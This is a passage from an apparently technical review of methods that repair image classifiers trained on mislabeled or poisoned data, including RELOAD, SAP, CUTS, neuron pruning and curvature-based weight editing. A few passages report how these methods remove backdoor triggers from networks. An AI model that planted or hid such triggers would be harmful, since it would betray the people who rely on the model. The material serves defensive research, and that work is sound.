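REM took about 11% of the original training time, but it needs the full training set and enough memory for the expanded network. Later work seems to have adopted the idea of regularity more than the method. For example, Mozafari and colleagues use regularity to explain why triggers and random label noise need different corrections, but they do not use any of the original training data.

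### RELOAD

A newer method goes back to training on the contaminated retain set. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, designed RELOAD for companies that want to delete personal data before they unlearn it. The company saves the gradient of the total loss at the end of training. Because the total loss is a sum over examples, subtracting the gradient on the retain set leaves the gradient on the deleted examples:

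$$\nabla L(D_f) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D_r)$$

RELOAD takes one gradient ascent step in this direction, reinitializes some of the weights, and then fine-tunes on the retain set until training converges.

RELOAD chooses weights in nearly the opposite way to SSD. For each weight, it divides the size of the forget-set gradient by the size of the gradient on all the data, and resets the weights with the smallest ratios. Newatia and colleagues reason that a small gradient means the weight already fits the forget set well. SSD treats weights with relatively large squared gradients as the important ones. RELOAD also adds the gradients before measuring their size, so positive and negative gradients can cancel, whereas SSD squares them first. Even allowing for this difference in calculation, the disagreement shows how uncertain it is which weights hold an unwanted association.

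Newatia and colleagues report that RELOAD works in the setting of Goel and colleagues even when the developer knows only 10% of the bad data, and that it handled every kind of corruption they tried at discovery rates below 80%. This is surprising, because fine-tuning on the remaining bad data should reintroduce the error. Their main demonstration uses 100 CIFAR-10 images with triggers, and Bad Teacher did better on the corresponding CIFAR-100 test, though it needed much more computation. A hundred bad images may also be a fairly easy test. In the Imagenette experiments with REM, the methods differed less with 100 bad images than with 1,000, which Schoepf and colleagues attribute to the weaker influence of the errors left in the retain set.

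## Correcting activations or weights without a forget set

Sometimes a developer has no forget set because nobody has checked the labels or the training data are gone. Two methods correct the trained model without one. Scaled Activation Projection (SAP) estimates which activations are typical of correctly labeled examples and weakens all others. CUTS estimates how wrong labels change the weights and moves the weights in the opposite direction. Both must be compared with a much simpler repair, fine-tuning the model on a small set of correctly labeled pictures.

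### How SAP works

Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a network that has fitted wrong labels produces spurious activations in its layers. Their method, SAP, suppresses these activations in five steps.

1. **Choose trusted examples.** SAP computes the finished model's loss on every training example and keeps the 1,000 with the lowest loss. This is small-loss selection with a very strict cutoff.
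2. **Collect activations.** It runs the trusted examples through the network and records the activations that enter each layer. In a convolutional layer, every position of the sliding window supplies one list of activations.
3. **Find the main directions.** A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions for each layer and measures how strongly the trusted activations extend along each one.
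4. **Scale the directions.** SAP keeps the strong directions almost unchanged and shrinks the weak ones.
5. **Fold the result into the weights.** It multiplies each layer's weights by the scaling matrix once, so the corrected network runs exactly as fast as before.

For one layer, let the columns of $R$ be the trusted activations. The decomposition is $R = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are the directions and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds their singular values $\sigma_i$. Each direction's share of the activations' total squared length is

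$$s_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

SAP keeps a fraction $\lambda_i$ of each direction:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\alpha s_i}{(\alpha - 1)s_i + 1}$$

This formula is easier to read in terms of odds. It is equivalent to

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{1 - \lambda_i} = \alpha \cdot \frac{s_i}{1 - s_i}$$

so SAP converts the share to odds, multiplies by $\alpha$ and converts back. The scaling matrix is $P = U\Lambda U^\top$, where $\Lambda$ has the fractions $\lambda_i$ on its diagonal, and the layer's weights change from $W$ to $WP$.

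### A projection in two dimensions

Suppose a layer receives two activations per picture, and the trusted set has two pictures, with activations (8.6, 5.2) and (7.4, 6.8). The decomposition gives the directions $u_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $u_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Along these directions, the pictures have coordinates (10, −1) and (10, 1). The squared coordinates add up to 200 along $u_1$ and 2 along $u_2$, so the shares are 99% and 1%.

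With $\alpha = 10$, the odds for $u_1$ rise from 100 to 1,000, and SAP keeps 99.9% of that direction. The odds for $u_2$ rise from 1/100 to 1/10, and SAP keeps 9.1% of it. The scaling matrix is

$$P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.67 & 0.44 \\ 0.44 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a cat picture labeled "dog" has activations (5, 10). It lies at 10 along $u_1$, like the trusted pictures, but at 5 along $u_2$, where the trusted pictures are all close to 0. Multiplying by $P$ moves it to (7.7, 6.4), close to the trusted pictures.

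Suppose a neuron with weights (−1, 1) helps produce the wrong answer. Its weighted sum is 5 for the mislabeled cat and negative for both trusted pictures, so after ReLU it responds only to the mislabeled one. SAP replaces its weights with (−0.24, −0.02). The sum for the mislabeled cat is then −1.4, and the neuron responds to none of the three pictures.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of directions, most with tiny shares, so $\alpha$ has to be much larger. Kodge and colleagues recommend 30,000. At that value, SAP keeps 99% of a direction whose share is 1 in 300, half of one whose share is 1 in 30,000 and 1% of one whose share is 1 in 3 million.

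SAP shrinks directions that are rarely active for the trusted pictures, but some of them may be necessary for recognizing unusual but correctly labeled pictures. SAP removes useful activations if $\alpha$ is too small and changes almost nothing if it is too large. Kodge and colleagues found that accuracy rose with $\alpha$ up to a point and then gradually declined.

SAP chooses its trusted examples with the finished model, so some may have wrong labels, since a network that has memorized a wrong label also has a low loss on it. A few wrong labels should do limited harm, because SAP needs only about 2% of the training set and uses the labels only to choose the examples. Using more than 1,000 examples brought no significant gain.

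### SAP's results

Kodge and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG11, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 10% or 25% label noise. Their "asymmetric" noise, called uneven noise here, gives each pair of classes its own random error rate. Their "hierarchical" noise confuses related classes, such as cats with dogs, and is closer to the usual meaning of asymmetric noise. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 at 25% noise, averaged over three seeds.

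| Dataset and noise | Noisy model | Fine-tuning | Scrub | SAP | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 79.5 | 85.2 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 79.8 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 86.3 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10, related classes | 86.4 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 54.8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 71.6 |
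| CIFAR-100, related classes | 57.8 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 71.2 |

SAP scored highest among the repairs in five of the six rows, though sometimes by very little. Across all settings, including VGG11 and 10% noise, it closed only about 40% of the average gap to retraining on CIFAR-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100.

SAP used less information than the methods it was compared with. Fine-tuning used 5,000 examples with labels known to be correct, and Scrub used 1,000 correct and 200 wrong ones. SAP used no examples whose labels were known to be correct or wrong, and Kodge and colleagues tuned it on validation data that contained the same noise as the training data. But when Scrub had 5,000 correct and 1,000 wrong examples, it matched SAP on CIFAR-10 and beat it by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. Tuning Scrub required searching 675 combinations of settings, compared with 16 values of $\alpha$ for SAP.

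Fine-tuning also did worse here than in Santana and Cordeiro's experiments, where it used every correctly labeled example. In the extended version of the paper, Kodge and colleagues report that accuracy fell drastically when they fine-tuned on the low-loss examples that SAP selects, which a developer could do without a list of wrong labels. Perhaps the examples a network fits best are too easy and too similar to train on, even if they are good enough for measuring typical activations.

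SAP also improved networks trained with methods designed to resist label noise. On CIFAR-10 with 25% symmetric noise, it raised the accuracy of four such methods by 0.9 to 4.0 points. The smallest gain was on the best of them, MentorMix, which rose from 89.6% to 90.5%. MentorMix alone was about four points better than SAP applied to an ordinarily trained network, so a developer who can still retrain would do better to start with MentorMix.

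Gains on real label noise were smaller. On Mini-WebVision, a set of web images, SAP raised accuracy from 63.8% to 64.7%. On Clothing1M, which has about a million clothing images with naturally occurring label errors, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 67.5% to 69.6% and of a vision transformer from 69.1% to 71.4%. These tests did not include fine-tuning on clean labels.

### Subtracting the corruption with CUTS

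SAP needs the training data to find its trusted examples, whereas CUTS (Corrective Unlearning in Task Space) does not need trusted examples. Mozafari and colleagues used CUTS for the CLIP correction described earlier.

CUTS builds on task vectors. A task vector is the change in a model's weights when developers fine-tune it on some task, written as one long list of numbers. Earlier researchers found that adding task vectors to a pretrained model can combine skills, and that subtracting one can partly remove a behavior, such as producing toxic language. Mozafari and colleagues propose that training on noisy data teaches a network two tasks at once. If $\theta_{\text{init}}$ stands for the weights before training, then

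$$\theta_o - \theta_{\text{init}} \approx \tau_{\text{clean}} + \tau_{\text{noise}}$$

Subtracting $\tau_{\text{noise}}$ from the noisy model would leave what it learned from the correct labels. The developer cannot compute this vector without the original data, but can estimate it:

1. Collect a small set of pictures similar to the training data, called the proxy set, and give them wrong labels of the suspected kind. For symmetric noise, the labels can be random.
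2. Fine-tune the noisy model on the proxy set until it fits nearly all these labels. Under symmetric noise, the result is almost a random classifier.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the proxy task vector, $\tau_p = \theta_{\text{proxy}} - \theta_o$.
4. Move the noisy model the opposite way, to $\theta_u = \theta_o - \alpha\tau_p$.

The symbol $\alpha$ now stands for the multiple of the fine-tuning change to subtract from the original weights. If fine-tuning on wrong labels raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting with $\alpha = 2$ lowers the original weight to 0.44.

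This can work for random label noise, even though the proxy set contains different pictures and different wrong labels from those the network memorized, because random wrong labels tend to lower the score of a picture's true class. For example, if the network gives a proxy cat picture a cat probability of 0.7 and the wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, training on that label lowers the cat score on average. Reversing the update raises the scores of the true classes without the developer having to name them.

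The measured directions fit this account fairly well. When Mozafari and colleagues gave the same images two different sets of random labels, the two task vectors pointed partly in the same direction. They subtract the average of two such vectors, which should reduce the part that depends on individual labels. The task vector for fine-tuning on correct labels had a cosine similarity of about −0.1 with the proxy vector under symmetric noise, and as low as −0.45 under asymmetric noise. Subtracting the proxy vector is therefore somewhat like training on correct labels, more so when the errors are systematic.

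Another measurement fits the two-task theory less well. The proxy vector was nearly perpendicular to $\theta_o - \theta_{\text{init}}$, the total change during training. If the proxy vector points along $\tau_{\text{noise}}$, the noise either accounts for only a small part of that total change or does not simply add to the clean part. CUTS can still improve the model in either case, but "subtracting the corruption" may not literally describe what it does.

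### Choosing the multiple without clean labels

The amount subtracted must be large enough to remove most of the damage but not so large that it breaks the network. With correct labels, a developer could try several multiples and keep the most accurate model. CUTS instead checks whether the network gives the same prediction for images it represents similarly.

For each multiple $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 4.0, the method runs the proxy pictures through the corrected model and takes the activations that feed the output layer, scaled to length 1. For each picture, it finds the $k$ others with the closest activations and computes the share that have the same predicted class. The self-agreement $SA(\alpha)$ is the average of this share over all the pictures. Label noise lowers it by making the activations of different classes overlap, and a good correction separates them again.

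A network that predicts "cat" for everything would have perfect agreement. To rule this out, CUTS subtracts a penalty for missing classes:

$$\text{score}(\alpha) = SA(\alpha) - \frac{\max(0,\ r - V(\alpha))}{r}$$

Here $V(\alpha)$ is the number of classes the model predicts for at least $k + 1$ pictures, and $r$ is the number of classes it should predict that often, usually all of them.

For CIFAR-10, the proxy set has 1,000 pictures, and Mozafari and colleagues set $k = 50$. Suppose that at $\alpha = 1.5$ an average of 45 out of 50 neighbors agree and all ten classes appear often enough, so the score is 0.90. Suppose also that at $\alpha = 4$ the network predicts "cat" for every picture. Agreement is then 1.00, but nine of the ten classes are missing, which lowers the score to 0.10, so CUTS chooses $\alpha = 1.5$.

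In the CLIP experiments that varied the size of the proxy set, the chosen multiple was larger at 60% noise than at 40%, as one would hope. However, self-agreement measures only consistency, so a network that labeled every cat a dog and every dog a cat could have a perfect score.

Networks with batch normalization layers, such as ResNets, need an extra precaution. These layers rescale activations using running averages, and fine-tuning on wrong labels shifts the averages considerably. Mozafari and colleagues found that subtracting this shift severely damaged the network, so they left the batch normalization values unchanged.

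### CUTS against clean fine-tuning and SAP

Mozafari and colleagues held out 2% of the training images before adding noise to the rest. CUTS used the held-out images with wrong labels, while clean fine-tuning and SAP used them with correct labels. The table gives average recovery rates in percent. DINOv3 is another large pretrained image network. The last column gives results for a random direction of the same length as the CUTS correction in each layer.

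| Network before noisy training | Settings | CUTS | Clean fine-tuning | SAP | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19 | 69.4 | 65.0 | 26.9 | −0.2 |
| DINOv3 | 5 | 73.5 | 61.9 | not tested | −5.4 |
| Random weights, selected settings | 9 | 34.7 | 31.3 | 27.2 | −150.0 |
| Random weights, all settings | 21 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 26.6 | −92.6 |

CUTS has the highest average in every row, but with CLIP its lead over clean fine-tuning depends on one setting, CIFAR-100 with 10% noise, where fine-tuning's recovery rate was −55%. Without that setting, both methods average about 72%.

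Clean fine-tuning was consistently much better than CUTS when most labels were wrong, which the averages don't show. With 80% symmetric noise, fine-tuning raised the CLIP model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 22.7% to 90.8%, while CUTS raised it to 80.9%. Fine-tuning was also more than nine points ahead on MNIST and CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate. At low noise rates, where there was little to repair, CUTS did slightly better on the CIFAR datasets. These synthetic tests used one fixed random seed, so differences of a point or less mean little.

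A larger proxy set did not help CUTS much. When the set grew from 2% to 10% of the training images, the recovery rate for CLIP on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise fell from 86.5% to 84.9%, and the rates in other settings changed by similar amounts.

On Clothing1M, Mozafari and colleagues trained a classifier on top of DINOv3 until it fitted 99.89% of the noisy training labels. They did not know what kind of noise the dataset contained, so they gave random labels to 1,000 proxy pictures from the validation set. The table shows averages over four runs with different proxy pictures and labels.

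| Model | Test accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy model | 66.42 | |
| Random direction | 66.47 | +0.05 |
| CUTS | 69.26 | +2.84 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 71.64 | +5.22 |

CUTS helped even though random labels probably don't closely resemble the real errors. But correct labels for the same number of pictures improved results nearly twice as much. At five seconds per picture, a person could label 1,000 in less than an hour and a half, so CUTS makes most sense where labeling requires scarce expertise.

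### Why pretraining matters

All three repairs recovered less, on average, when the network had started from random weights. The averages in the main comparison mix different datasets, which makes the effect of pretraining hard to judge. For a fairer comparison, the averages below cover only the 14 CIFAR settings that three of the networks share, using the accuracies that Mozafari and colleagues report.

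| Network | CUTS | Clean fine-tuning | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet | 29% | 27% | 6% |
| CLIP, same kind of transformer | 65% | 58% | 13% |

CUTS recovered about an eighth of the lost accuracy on CIFAR with random starting weights. Its average of 34.7% is higher mainly because it includes MNIST, where CUTS repaired a network with one hidden layer much more successfully.

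Mozafari and colleagues attribute the effect to weight disentanglement, a property earlier researchers found in models after large-scale pretraining. In a disentangled network, the weight changes for different tasks affect mostly different behaviors, so subtracting one task vector does little harm to the other tasks. A CLIP model can already tell cats from dogs in most pictures before it is fine-tuned on noisy labels, and the fine-tuning changes its weights only slightly. A network that starts from random weights has to learn to recognize cats from the noisy data itself, and the same weights are likely to hold both the useful patterns and the memorized exceptions.

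They also tested ResNets of several sizes on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, and CUTS recovered more with better pretrained weights. This supports the explanation, but pretraining helped fine-tuning on clean data almost as much, and fine-tuning does not subtract anything. A pretrained network may simply keep its general knowledge of images through noisy training, so any reasonable repair method can use it.

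The random-direction control rules out the trivial explanation that any change of the right size would weaken memorization of the labels. With CLIP, a random change had almost no effect. With ResNet-18 trained from random weights on CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy from 38.3% to 1.0% at 40% noise, the same as guessing. Mozafari and colleagues infer that only a few directions matter much in a strongly pretrained network, whereas many do in one trained from scratch. However, the random change was matched in size to the CUTS correction in each network, so its size may have differed between networks, which would also affect how much damage it did. Clean fine-tuning is a more demanding control, because a random direction among millions of weights is easy to beat.

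Another repair is possible when the pretrained weights are available, as they are for CLIP. Mozafari and colleagues moved in a straight line from the pretrained weights to those of the model trained on noisy labels, measuring accuracy along the way. At first the network fitted the clean examples, and test accuracy rose. Closer to the noisy model, it began to fit the wrong labels, and test accuracy fell. A developer can therefore use a validation set to choose the best point on the line, which works like early stopping but is done after training.

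### Why SAP did worse in the second comparison

SAP beat fine-tuning on average in its developers' experiments, but with CLIP it recovered much less than fine-tuning did. Mozafari and colleagues were surprised by this and suggest that SAP depends on low-loss training examples. They had assumed the training data were unavailable, so they gave SAP correctly labeled held-out images that the noisy model had never fitted. The model's activations on these images may already contain the distortions SAP is supposed to remove, in which case SAP would keep the distorted directions as if they were clean.

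This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. SAP also used held-out images in the ResNet-18 tests, where it did about as well as the other two methods. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, SAP and CUTS both raised accuracy from 77.9% to 81.2%. SAP fell far behind only with pretrained transformers, where the other methods raised accuracy and SAP did not. Its developers, though, reported a gain with a pretrained transformer on Clothing1M, using low-loss training examples. Running SAP with such examples on the noisy CLIP models would test the explanation directly, but Mozafari and colleagues did not include that experiment.

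### What each method assumes

| Method | Original training data | Correct labels | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Needed to find low-loss examples | Not needed | Not needed |
| CUTS | Not needed, but similar pictures are | Not needed for symmetric noise | Needed, at least as a guess |
| Clean fine-tuning | Not needed | Needed for a small set | Not needed |

CUTS works without correct labels only when the noise is roughly symmetric. To imitate annotators who label maples "oak", a developer has to know which pictures show maples and label those "oak". Mozafari and colleagues used the true classes and the exact pattern of errors to build the proxy set for their asymmetric tests. A developer with that information could usually fine-tune on the correct labels instead. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, fine-tuning on correct labels gave the CLIP model 96.4% accuracy, compared with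 95.5% for CUTS.

Knowing the kind of corruption helps more against backdoor triggers. When 2% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures contained a trigger, fine-tuning CLIP on clean pictures left the attack's success rate at 100%, because none of those pictures contained the trigger. CUTS, using a proxy set that contained the trigger, reduced the rate to 0.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by two points.

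## Which neurons hold the wrong labels, and what removing them does

SAP and CUTS adjust whole layers, whereas neuron pruning removes individual neurons. Pruning assumes that some neurons do much more to produce the wrong labels than to classify everything else. Researchers have tested this assumption by deliberately mislabeling some training examples, then resetting layers or removing neurons and counting how many of the wrong labels the model still predicts.

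### The search for a memorizing layer

Several earlier studies concluded that networks memorize in their last few layers. If so, a developer could repair a network by retraining only those layers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN with two ResNets and a small vision transformer. They changed 10% of the labels to a random wrong class and trained each network for 50 epochs.

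Compared layer by layer, the gradient from all the clean examples and the gradient from all the mislabeled ones had about the same length, although clean examples outnumbered mislabeled ones nine to one. An average mislabeled example therefore contributed about nine times as much as a clean one. No layer stood out as receiving most of its gradient from the mislabeled examples.

The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network was memorizing the wrong labels, with a cosine similarity mostly below −0.75 between epochs 10 and 30. Maini and colleagues infer that learning the wrong labels interferes with learning the clean ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two gradients add up to the total gradient, which training pushes toward zero. When the total is much shorter than either part, the parts must have similar lengths and nearly opposite directions.

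Next, they rewound one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Rewinding the last layers hardly changed how many wrong labels the network reproduced, even when the earlier epoch came before most of the memorization. The layers that mattered varied. In ResNet-50, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The layers that mattered for wrong labels were largely the same ones that mattered for clean examples.

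Rewinding a layer may look harmless only because that layer finished learning early. To rule this out, Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights and retrained it on clean examples only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled pictures their wrong labels, although the reset layer had been retrained without those pictures.

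This can happen because the frozen layers have changed how the network represents the mislabeled pictures. Suppose these layers give a cat mislabeled as a dog almost the same activations as a typical dog. A new output layer, trained only on correct labels, learns to classify such activations as "dog" and so reproduces the wrong label. Retraining only the last layer on clean data, a common repair that takes little compute, can therefore leave the memorized labels in place.

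If retraining a layer brings back the wrong labels, the other layers must contain enough information to produce them. Failure to bring them back does not prove that the layer held them, because the retraining may have found a different solution. On MNIST, retraining the fifth layer of ResNet-9 brought back more than 70% of the wrong labels at one point but fewer than 10% by the end. The other layers evidently still contained the information even though the finished network no longer used it, so retraining a layer can remove wrong labels that were not stored there.

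### How few neurons it takes

Maini and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of neurons whose removal changes a prediction. In a convolutional layer, they counted a whole channel as one neuron. For an example $x$ with label $y$, the search picks the neuron

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \left[ \nabla \left( \ell(x, y) - L_{\text{batch}} \right) \right]_j$$

where $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the average loss on a random batch of training examples. The first term favors neurons that matter for this example, and the second penalizes neurons that matter for the others. The search sets the chosen neuron's output to zero and repeats until the network predicts a different class. Tiny, precisely chosen changes can flip almost any prediction, so they averaged each prediction over five noisy copies of the picture to avoid being misled by this.

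The search covered 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabeled CIFAR-10 pictures, using ResNet-9. Changing the network's prediction required removing an average of 15.7 neurons for a clean picture but only 5.1 for a memorized, mislabeled one. More than 90% of the memorized pictures required removing fewer than 10 neurons. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after removing the neurons for a mislabeled picture than after removing those for a clean one. The chosen neurons were scattered over many layers, in a similar pattern for both groups.

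The count can also help detect wrong labels, since an example that needs very few removals is suspect. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random mislabeled example as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.89. Two simpler signals had AUCs of 0.87 (how late the network learns an example) and 0.93 (how quickly it forgets one when it trains on other data). The search is therefore not worth its extra computation for detection alone.

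A low count shows that a prediction is fragile, but it doesn't establish that five neurons store it. Dozens of channels may support the prediction "cat" for an ordinary cat, so removing five of them doesn't change the prediction. The wrong label on a mislabeled cat may depend on many small contributions that only just outweigh the evidence for "cat", in which case removing any of the largest would flip the prediction. The search also stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so the new prediction may be wrong too.

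### Choosing the memorizing neurons in advance

The same paper introduces example-tied dropout, which decides before training which neurons will memorize. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Example-tied dropout uses fixed selections instead:

1. In each layer, a fixed share of the neurons is active for every example. These are the generalization neurons.
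2. Each training example also gets its own small selection from the remaining neurons, the memorization neurons. They are active whenever that example comes up.
3. After training, the developer switches off all the memorization neurons.

In a layer of 100 neurons, for instance, 40 might always be active, and each picture might activate 20 of the other 60. All the pictures train the 40 shared neurons, so updates from other pictures soon overwrite an adjustment there that fits one wrong label. Fewer pictures train each of the 20 additional neurons, which makes them a better place to store the wrong label.

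The table gives accuracy in percent before and after Maini and colleagues switched off the memorization neurons of a ResNet-9. For the mislabeled training pictures, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label.

| Dataset | Clean training pictures | Mislabeled training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
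| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

With these neurons removed, the network fitted almost none of the wrong labels. A network with ordinary dropout at a comparable setting still fitted 99.5% of them on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose by only 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on SVHN.

Removing the neurons also made the network stop predicting about 4,100 correct CIFAR-10 labels, nearly as many as the roughly 4,800 wrong ones it stopped predicting. Most of those 4,100 pictures were unusual or ambiguous, and some were already mislabeled in the original dataset. Using more generalization neurons preserved more of the clean labels but also more of the wrong ones. Across 12 settings, accuracy after removal ranged from 84.2% to 95.0% on the clean pictures and from 2.8% to 6.9% on the wrong labels.

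Example-tied dropout must be used from the start of training, so it cannot repair an existing model. REM, described earlier, adapts the idea by adding the extra neurons after training. Schoepf and colleagues also tested the original version and found that it removes the influence of random wrong labels but fails on errors that share a pattern, such as backdoor triggers. A pattern shared by many bad examples trains the generalization neurons just as a real pattern would, so it remains after the memorization neurons are removed.

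### A network with separate memorizing neurons

Ordinary training doesn't set neurons aside for memorization, but in at least one kind of network, separate neurons end up memorizing anyway. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. They trained on half of the 9,409 possible input pairs and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones.

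This task has a known solution, in which each neuron's weights form a wave. A neuron has one weight for each possible value of the first number $m$ and one for each value of the second number $n$. In the solution, these weights are $\cos(2\pi k m/97 + a)$ and $\cos(2\pi k n/97 + b)$, where $k$ is the neuron's frequency and $a$ and $b$ are arbitrary shifts. The neuron adds the two and squares the result. The square contains the product of the two waves, and since

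$$2\cos A \cos B = \cos(A + B) + \cos(A - B)$$

part of the neuron's activation is a wave in $m + n$. Its output weights form a matching wave over the possible answers $q$, so its useful contribution to the score of $q$ is proportional to

$$\cos\left( \frac{2\pi k (m + n - q)}{97} \right)$$

When $q$ is the correct remainder, this equals 1 at every frequency, so all the neurons support the same answer. For any other $q$, the contributions of neurons with different frequencies largely cancel. The leftover terms depend on the arbitrary shifts and average out over many neurons.

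A neuron that has learned the rule should therefore have weights with a single frequency, while a neuron that memorizes random answers should have irregular weights. Doshi and colleagues measure the difference with the inverse participation ratio. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into waves and gives the magnitude $c_j$ of each one. The ratio is

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^4}{\left( \sum_j c_j^2 \right)^2}$$

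For magnitudes (1, 0, 0, 0), a pure wave, the ratio is 1/1² = 1. For (1, 1, 1, 1), where all four frequencies are equally strong, it is 4/4² = 0.25. For (3, 1, 1, 1), a mostly regular list, it is 84/144 = 0.58. Each neuron's score is the average of this ratio over its two lists of input weights and its list of output weights.

Without weight decay or other measures against memorization, the trained network had two distinct groups of neurons, one with high ratios and one with low. When Doshi and colleagues pruned the neurons one by one from the lowest ratio up, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorized but stayed accurate on clean training sums and test sums. When they pruned from the highest ratio down, the network kept the memorized answers and lost the rule.

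This is the clearest evidence that pruning can separate memorization from general knowledge, but the method is far from a practical repair. The ratio identifies the right neurons only because researchers already knew what the solution looks like, and nobody knows the ideal weights for a task like recognizing cats. Test accuracy was also close to 100% before pruning, so memorizing the wrong answers had not hurt the network's performance on new sums, and there was no lost accuracy to recover.

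Pruning would probably not have helped where the wrong answers did cause harm. With too little data or too many wrong answers, the networks fitted the training set but did no better than guessing on the test set. Such a network has not learned the rule, so removing its memorizing neurons should leave little that works.

Doshi and colleagues also prevented the memorization during training. Strong weight decay left almost no low-ratio neurons, and the network gave correct answers even to the mislabeled training sums. With batch normalization, the low-ratio neurons remained, but the network learned to scale down their outputs, which is close to pruning them.

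### Transformers that reuse the same neurons

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that small transformers, the kind of layered network behind most language models, memorize wrong answers with much of the machinery they use for correct ones. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers wrong. They also trained an eight-layer model to combine two facts, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on. Both models eventually fit nearly all the wrong answers while remaining almost perfect on new questions.

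The addition model still computed the correct answers to many of the sums whose wrong labels it had memorized. Du and colleagues decoded the model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output. Decoding shortly before the last layer gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. After the last layer, the model gave the memorized digit almost every time.

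In the two-fact task, when Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the activations, the model also became worse at recalling wrong answers, even though it could in principle have memorized them without working out who the mentor was. Similarly, when they traced which connections mattered for each kind of answer, the connections for correct answers were often a subset of those for memorized ones.

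One neuron shows this overlap. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Early in training, the neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, which is useful for choosing the first digit. After memorization, it still followed this pattern for most sums, but its activation for 3536 + 4028 had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic, a small exception added to a generally useful response. Pruning the neuron would not restore the missing activation and would remove a response the model uses for thousands of other sums.

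Replacing the neurons' activations with those of a checkpoint from before memorization suppressed the memorized answers, and the model remained accurate on new sums. This is good evidence that changes in the neurons' activations cause the memorization, but it is of little use as a repair, since a developer with such a checkpoint could use it in place of the final model.

Depth may explain why these results differ from those of Doshi and colleagues. A deeper network can compute the right answer and then override it for particular examples in later layers, which a network with one hidden layer lacks. However, the experiments also differ in noise rate, training method and type of neuron, and these could explain the difference instead. The transformers were small, although a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on the addition task also produced correct answers in its early layers and memorized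 ones in its later layers.

### Removing directions instead of neurons

Even if the same neurons take part in both tasks, a network may combine them differently. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) for ordinary dogs and (1, −1) for a cat mislabeled "dog". Pruning either neuron affects both patterns, but the patterns are perpendicular, so a change to the weights can suppress one and keep the other. SAP and *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) use this fact in different ways.

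They sort directions in the weights by how sharply the loss curves along them. The loss on a single memorized example tends to curve sharply, because a small change to the weights can undo the memorization, but the sensitive directions differ from one memorized example to the next. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one example and 0 for 9,999 others, its average curvature is 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 for every example. Averaged over many examples, the directions that serve memorization therefore look flat compared with the directions that many examples share.

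For each weight matrix $W$, the method has four steps:

1. Collect the activations $a$ that enter the layer and the gradients $g$ at its output for a sample of the training data.
2. Compute the averages $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $A$, and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ those of $G$.
3. Split $W$ into components $u_i v_j^\top$, each with the coefficient $u_i^\top W v_j$ and an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
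4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for the gradients and 4 and 1 for the activations. The four components then have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. The first component accounts for only 72% of the total, so to keep at least 75%, the method retains the first two and deletes the other two.

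The estimate computes gradients from labels sampled from the network's own predictions, so it does not use the training labels. The edit itself uses no forget set, whereas Selective Synaptic Dampening needs one to choose which weights to dampen.

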